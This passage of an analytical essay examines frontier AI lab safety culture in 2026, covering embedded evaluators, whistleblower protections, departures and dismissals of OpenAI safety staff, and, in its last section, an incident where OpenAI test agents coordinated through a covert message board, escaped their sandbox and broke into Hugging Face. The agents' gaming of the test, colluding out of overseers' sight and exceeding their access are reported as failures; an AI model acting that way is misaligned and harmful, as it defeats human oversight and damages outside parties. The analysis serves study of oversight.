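| Part of the nuclear system | What frontier labs had in November 2026 |
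|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Occasional tests of each other's models, but no inspection of working practices |
| Ratings based on site visits | Public grades from outsiders who make no visits |
| Pressure from other chief executives | Public statements, with no regular comparison of safety records |
| Insurers who charge more for poor practice | No known industry-wide equivalent |
| A regulator that can stop operations | No American licence to train or release a model, though some state and EU rules carry fines |

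American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience, so it's hard to say how much.

AI labs would find INPO's method harder to copy. Most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a control room. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see methods worth a great deal to her employer. Labs that set rules together could also use them to keep out smaller rivals. Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar writing in Live Science, takes this danger seriously and thinks private oversight works only with public authority behind it. Elon Musk has suggested peer review before advanced models are released, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American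 stockbrokers. Either proposal could give the labs something like INPO, but without a regulator behind it.

### Assessing a culture from outside

Outsiders can assess an organization's safety culture by inspecting it on site. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign experts to nuclear plants to watch procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and study past decisions. The teams assess whether leaders are committed to safety, whether employees understand the risks and report problems, and how much money and time safety gets. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers want similar audits of AI developers, partly because tests of the models are still unreliable.

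The method works best when inspectors compare several kinds of evidence. For example, a lab's written policy may let any engineer stop a training run. Inspectors could survey staff anonymously about whether they would dare to do so, then find out who last stopped a run and what happened to that person. If 80% of managers believe that anyone can stop a run but only 30% of engineers agree, the policy isn't working, even though it is well written.

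Who chooses the interviewees also matters. Suppose one engineer in ten knows that the night shift mutes alarms and would admit it in private. Inspectors who interview 20 engineers at random have an 88% chance of meeting at least one of these engineers. If the lab picks the 20, the inspectors could easily meet none.

Even good inspections can become a formality, because a lab that knows the questions can prepare its staff to give the answers and documents inspectors want. Unannounced visits and questions about particular incidents make this harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety visits are also limited as a model for enforcement, because governments have to invite the teams and needn't follow their advice.

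No outsider has published a culture assessment of this kind for a frontier lab. The best-known substitute is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, including their risk assessments, safety frameworks and governance, and gave none of them better than a C+. The panel used public information and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported that outside organisations had tested early versions of its o3 model.

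A grader can compare that answer with OpenAI's published system card, but she can't see whether a worrying result changed the launch or how staff treated the person who found it. The index credited OpenAI with being the only company to publish its full whistleblowing policy, but a grader can't tell from the policy whether employees feel safe using it. The grades are therefore a better measure of what a company discloses and promises than of how its staff behave.

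### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, could see much more. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would host them, and Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with employee-level access.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

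These terms are better than the ones the labs first wanted. Reuters had reported that both companies sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Other evaluators at Anthropic still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs approval before publishing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms vary.

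| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
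| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what Apollo's staff couldn't examine. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

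The pilot gives evaluators much less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be told before they discuss anything substantive, so an engineer with a complaint about her manager would be unwise to take it to them first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

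For safety culture, what evaluators examine matters even more than how much access they have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The projects examine models, tests and training runs, while INPO's inspectors would also ask who responds to alarms.

Evaluators who hope to be invited back, such as METR's staff, have a reason to be tactful, and money can add to the pressure. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Yet it directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from evaluators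 that opposes such ties. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but it profits when Anthropic's products sell. If a levy on all the labs paid for evaluations and a public body chose the evaluators, this problem would largely be solved, and evaluators could criticise one lab without worrying about who would hire them next.

There may also be too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, admits that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank regulators' practice of keeping resident examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, responds that banks get much larger teams with decades of practice, and that six people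 will struggle just to read what a frontier lab produces.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

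Small teams can still find important problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence for giving outsiders access, but it doesn't show that two people could have assessed the whole company.

### Accords, audits and whistleblowers

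The labs can end all these arrangements when the contracts run out. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't prevent this, because it is voluntary. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy it. But the agreements don't satisfy Altman's earlier pledge, so a company can use a weaker promise to distract from dropping a stronger one.

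Illinois's audit law goes further by requiring outside audits. But these audits won't do much to change a lab's daily habits if the auditor reads only the documents the company prepares. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, labs may also hire large consultancies that know how to audit paperwork but have little experience with training runs.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties if they don't follow it. This makes a voluntary policy partly enforceable, but a developer can still rewrite the policy if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the cost of the delay in the example at the start of this section.

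A lawsuit may be a bigger threat. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which none of OpenAI's invited evaluators can do.

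Inspectors and lawyers need insiders to tell them where to look. California's law forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. However, these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. A network engineer who notices a gap in a sandbox might have to rely on weaker general laws.

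The list of people she can tell also leaves out independent evaluators and journalists. That gap matters because two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, though the company disputes this.

The EU protects a wider group. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and they cover contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. If an employer treats someone worse after they make a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. In some cases the rules also protect people who go to the press, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and much of what worries safety researchers is still legal. The rules are also unlikely to help an engineer who is employed and works in San Francisco,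 where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

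## What happened to safety teams and staff who objected

Whistleblower laws help a researcher only after she is in a dispute with her employer. Before that, her influence depends on whether she gets computing power for her experiments, whether anyone has to listen when she objects, and how freely she can talk to people outside the company. OpenAI has a long public record on these points because many of its safety staff have left and described what they saw.

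### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then its chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise to the team as 20% of the company's total computing power, but OpenAI promised only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the whole company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% to just over 1% by the fourth year.

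The magazine Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation never came close to the promised 20%. When Leike resigned a few days earlier, he wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. The company's leaders replied that they didn't yet know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed launches, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

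Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months, saying that it was integrating the group into its other research. Leike joined Anthropic later that May, and the team's research continued, partly there. In December 2023 the team had published work on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic later gave to its nine Claude agents.

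Less than two weeks after closing the team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described it as a new team with the same task, led by Sam Altman. But the committee does no research. It makes recommendations on safety decisions, which replaces only some of the team's authority. The committee was supposed to check Altman, and it became more independent of him when he gave up his seat in September 2024.

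### The exit agreements

Unlike Leike, many former employees thought they couldn't criticise OpenAI in public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign when he left in April. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

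Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Few former employees had complained in public before May 2024, but others may have kept quiet because, under the agreements, speaking could have cost them most of their savings.

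Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Obsolete reports that Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who reviewed how people misused GPT-3, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024.

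### Changes of leadership

OpenAI's safety leaders have rarely stayed in one job for long. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work from Jan Leike and left for Anthropic within three months. When Miles Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved his team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. The head of preparedness has also changed several times.

| From | Who ran preparedness | What happened next |
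|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024 |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | He stepped down in spring 2025 to work as an intern on a healthcare team |
| Spring 2025 | Several teams, with no single head | OpenAI advertised for a head in December 2025 |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He had come from a safety team at Anthropic |

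That makes four arrangements in 28 months. Some of the changes may have been good for the people involved, and Candela described his as a chance to build things again. But a head of preparedness sometimes has to tell powerful colleagues that a launch must wait, and a newcomer needs time to earn their trust. One unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, much can depend on who holds the post.

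In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, about seven people whose job was to explain and promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and gave the members other work. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

The explanation is plausible because the team was small and, despite its name, wasn't the group that trained models to behave well. Achiam could also still speak freely. Eight months later, while still working at the company, he publicly endorsed the core of David Robinson's criticism of it.

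OpenAI closed three teams responsible for long-term risks in less than two years, and the closures look worse together than separately. Team members could often continue similar work elsewhere in the company, but a promise to a team, such as the 20% of compute, is hard to enforce once that team is gone.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

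The dispute concerned how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers used it to find out what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been doing. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but its supervisors would see less. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that urged developers to keep the reasoning readable.

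In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. Greenblatt was also under contract to help METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

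On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the employees had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

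They then published what the company had told them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; agreement between companies on readable reasoning | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
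| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three say these reasons were pretexts. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. In a four-page letter of 8 October, the three denied being the source of The Information's article and warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

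OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said OpenAI never dismisses employees for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

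The two sides agree on a lot. OpenAI investigated a leak, some of the three used disappearing messages to talk to an outsider, and Wang had access to an executive's inbox. The company doesn't deny that all three had raised safety concerns, and it says it strongly agrees with their recommendations to embed outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable, and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers.

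OpenAI and the three disagree about why the company acted, and the evidence that could settle this isn't public. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, who received it or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics. OpenAI also hasn't explained Wang's case, since its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself. The three haven't proved their case either. Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt could be decisive if he had it in writing, but it might cover only some of what they discussed. Disappearing messages may be a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley, as Korbak says, but they can't be used afterwards to clear anyone.

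It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The policy would look like a pretext if half the safety staff used Signal with outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only its most outspoken critics. The company's account would be much more convincing if it had dismissed people on product teams for similar conduct.

OpenAI may have a good reason to say little, because saying more could expose it to a lawsuit or reveal the secret it was trying to protect. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* suggests an earlier case may also have made it cautious. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on Superalignment, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, which was to share what he considered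 a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about the danger of espionage, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Many people sided with him once they could compare the offence with the punishment.

Before their dismissal, the three had been free to complain. Balesni wrote publicly that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. OpenAI apparently did not punish all criticism, but it may tolerate strong opinions more readily than conversations with outsiders who can check its claims.

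Those conversations are hard to keep separate from trade secrets. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on the model's internal design, which labs guard more closely than almost anything else. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR. A researcher who thinks a new design is dangerous must therefore either explain the problem to an outside expert in general terms or risk revealing those secrets. She could stay within the rules if they specified exactly what she may share. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them at all. This fear can do harm even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

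*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the episode shows how labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

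OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators on 16 November. The three had feared it would use the dismissals to end that work. But all three criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. In a post quoted by Zvi, Balesni recalled that evaluators were still haggling over small improvements in access during his last week, and that nobody could tell him why. The agreement with Apollo Research makes clear which employees are approved by listing them, but the list excludes most employees.

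California's lawsuit could eventually make more evidence public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If that is true, the staff who wrote the policies lacked the authority to enforce them. The state also complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These allegations are untested and concern security incidents, and any internal records that emerge may not cover the three dismissals.

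### Two resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-focused company, but some Anthropic staff have since resigned in protest. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left on 9 February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, not only AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to act on their values, including inside Anthropic.

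Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The two events may not be connected, since Sharma named no particular decision in his letter and said he might study poetry next. The letter is evidence that a senior member of the safety staff felt pressure to compromise, but it contains little about what Anthropic had done.

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, saying that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His complaint was about the race between companies, so even a perfectly run safety team at Anthropic wouldn't have resolved it.

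*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Within days, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), Dario Amodei published his plan to slow the industry down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman then made a similar promise. Amodei may have been planning this anyway, since agents had attacked real companies in July and more than a thousand lab employees had already asked governments to prepare for a slower pace.

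Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. METR couldn't have written that report without help from inside OpenAI, and Korbak gave much of that help. His contact with METR therefore contributed to a resignation at a second lab, and perhaps to promises from both labs. If employees become too frightened to help evaluators, outsiders will lose some of the evidence that made the protest persuasive.

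### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other frontier labs have had fewer public disputes of this kind. The best-documented protest at Google DeepMind was a May 2024 letter in which nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the staff, asked the company to end its military contracts. In August, some of them told Time they had received no meaningful response.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. The breakup attracted much less attention than OpenAI's closure of Superalignment six months later, perhaps because no well-known leader resigned over it. A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" at the company. The remark suggests that few people there would be left to object, though one unnamed source is weak evidence.

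We shouldn't rank labs by the number of people who leave in protest. A lab that recruits hundreds of researchers because they worry about AI will probably have more protest resignations than one that recruits hardly any, even though it may be the safer lab.

### Whether staff can put pressure on a lab

Some people hope that safety staff can change a lab by threatening to leave. Labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can easily find other jobs, so an executive might accept their demands rather than lose them. Past collective protests give this argument some support.

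| Protest | Who took part | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to OpenAI's board, November 2023 | About 95% of OpenAI's staff | The board's resignation and Altman's return | Altman was back within days |
| Letter on military contracts, May 2024 | Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind | An end to the contracts | No meaningful response by August |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 11 current and former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind | Freedom to criticise, and safe ways to report risks | California later protected some employees by law |
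| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier labs | US support for tools to slow AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The clearest success for staff protest went against the people most worried about safety. Three OpenAI directors concerned about the risks of AGI lost their seats after helping to dismiss Altman. Employees brought him back with a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which would have left OpenAI with almost nobody and might have made its employees' shares nearly worthless. Several members of the safety staff, including Leike and Kokotajlo, apparently didn't sign the letter.

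OpenAI also backed down quickly on the exit agreements. Every employee, including the engineers who built its best-selling products, held equity on similar terms and so had reason to care. The promise of computing power mattered directly to only one small team, and OpenAI seems to have faced no comparable consequences for breaking it. Staff pressure probably works best when a grievance affects people the company can't replace, and many safety grievances don't affect such people.

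The "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbade criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board and regulators, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public when everything else had failed. Nearly half of the signatories withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. But the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and this was partly why they gave so few details.

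The 2026 letter had about a hundred times as many signatures. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after the letter launched, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists 1,386. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its AI lab in 2025, are among those who left comments on the site.

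Such broad support was possible because the signatories asked so little of the labs. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down later, and didn't ask their employers to slow down. An employee took little risk by signing a letter that her own company endorsed within a day, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how many people are worried than of how free they are to object. The letter did give executives a term for what they might do, and by September both Amodei and Altman were talking about "pacing" the frontier, as Wang had first called it.

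Staff also lose leverage when they carry out a threat to leave. When the most worried researchers resign, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and the next objection has fewer supporters. Safety staff who move to a rival can do good work there, as Leike has, but they no longer have a say in what their old company releases.

Safety researchers can also gain influence by joining a lab's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined its non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. The next day he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In later public lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s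 most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

OpenAI evidently accepts blunt criticism from Christiano, a director, but he doesn't depend on a manager for promotion and his main job is elsewhere, so his example tells us little about what would happen to a junior engineer who said the same. Criticism from insiders can also be used against the company in a lawsuit, as when California's lawyers quoted a sentence from his statement in their complaint.

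### How much the departures prove

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained after several months of departures. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for this drop, because if each of the 30 had an independent 15% chance of leaving in that time, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 26,000.

But these people didn't decide independently. After Leike and Sutskever left, their team had much less reason to stay, and Anthropic was an obvious place to go. Kokotajlo was also a critic of the company, and he had to decide which jobs counted as AGI safety. To learn whether OpenAI treated its safety staff worse than others, we would need the same figure for a team such as pre-training over the same months. Two co-founders left alignment jobs that year, but senior people were leaving other parts of OpenAI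 too.

A public resignation in protest is weaker evidence that a lab ignores its safety staff than a broken promise about computing power or a contract that threatens people's savings. Suppose a lab that ignores its safety staff has a 90% chance of at least one such resignation in a year, and a lab that listens to them has a 60% chance because it employs so many worried people. If we began by thinking the two kinds of lab equally likely, one resignation would raise the probability that this lab ignores its staff only from 50% to 60%. The broken promise or the contract should change our minds far more, because a lab that listened to its safety staff would be much less likely to produce either.

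The successes of safety staff are also much harder to see. Staff don't write open letters when a manager accepts their objection and fixes the sandbox. OpenAI promptly announced its worries about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Somebody inside each company presumably argued for those decisions, but we don't know who, how hard they had to argue or how many similar arguments their colleagues lost.

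## What the 2026 agent incidents showed about lab practice

Arguments over safety inside a lab rarely become public, but the agent incidents of 2026 are a partial exception. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a timeline of what the agents did, which alarms went off and how staff responded. We can compare how the lab handled a real emergency with the practices that safety engineers recommend.

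### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To see the most its models could do, it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, and let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it deliberately removes some protections, so the remaining ones have to be stronger.

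Many of the tasks probably had no solution, and agents that couldn't pass honestly kept looking for another way to pass. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

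The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't built such a check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack.

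### Four chances to stop it

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get past an internal service that supplies software, and began leaving each other notes on it | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
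| Saturday 27 June | Explored OpenAI's research network | An alarm went off, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July, a weekend | Overloaded the service, having already taken control of it | Responders took it offline and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July, Saturday to Monday | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
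| Sunday 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led OpenAI to the cause |

People at OpenAI could have acted at least four times: in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July, and when somebody allowed the tests to resume two days later. The on-call staff probably had the best chance, because they had already traced the alarm to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. In their defence, agents taking a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so the alarm could have seemed like a sign that the test was working. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when they treated damaged seals as a problem they already understood.

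The responders on 5 July handled the software problem competently. They took the service down that day, and OpenAI reported the flaw to its supplier the next day. But they closed one route without finding out why agents had been looking for it. The leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. An organisation with the high-reliability habit of looking beyond the first convenient explanation would have kept the tests paused until somebody could explain the agents' behaviour.

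OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios' account fits 27 June better, because staff saw the warning that day and chose to continue.

The delay also affected the model. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and training sometimes rewarded agents for using such shortcuts. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs. Fixing the problem promptly in May might have prevented the model from learning some of the behaviour it showed in July.

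### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, which OpenAI's own alarms never caught. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

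The alarm of 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems and came eleven and a half days after the agents had got back onto the internet. While investigating it, staff found stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's case. OpenAI then disclosed this quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and the public on 21 July.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving this family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. A lab can't reliably stop a model unless it has a complete list of where the model is running.

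### The model's behaviour and the lab's failures

The model plainly misbehaved. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Preventing this is a job for alignment researchers, and David Robinson may be right that nobody yet knows how to do it.

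The other failures were organisational. A lab could have fixed them without understanding why the model acted as it did, and anyone doing the hazard analysis described earlier would have looked for all of them.

| Failure | What went wrong | How a hazard analyst might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Agents had impossible tasks and no honest way to pass | By asking what a persistent agent does when it can't succeed |
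| Isolation | Separate sandboxes shared one software service and one set of login details | By looking for a weakness common to several barriers |
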